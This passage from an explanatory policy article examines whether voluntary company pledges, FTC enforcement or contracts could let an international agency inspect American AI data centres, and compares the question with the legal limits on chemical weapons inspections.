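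A company's public promise may have some legal force. Cato mentions that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that broke its promise. But the commission enforces American consumer law, and an international agency could not ask it to inspect a data centre. A company could also avoid enforcement by publicly changing its promise. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". If Congress did so, it could also require companies to admit an international inspector, but that authority would come from the new law and the treaty behind it.

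Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres where Anthropic and OpenAI train their models, did not join the September commitment. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten pledges on human-centred AI that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted after a meeting with King Charles. A pledge to develop AI responsibly does not grant access to a data centre.

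Even a willing company can give up only its own rights. Google can let visitors into its building, but only the United States can authorise foreign officials to exercise public powers on American soil. An international agency that came at Google's invitation would therefore have no power to demand a document or stop a run. It could perhaps serve as the outside auditor that the September commitment calls for, but its rights would then come from a contract with the company it was auditing and would end when the contract did.

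Governments could make such contracts harder to refuse, for example by buying computing services only from companies that admit the agency. Congress ruled this out for chemical weapons inspections in the 1998 statute, which bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right as a condition of a federal contract or benefit. Data centre owners would want the same protection in an AI law. If they got it, the agency would still need a warrant to inspect any company that refused.
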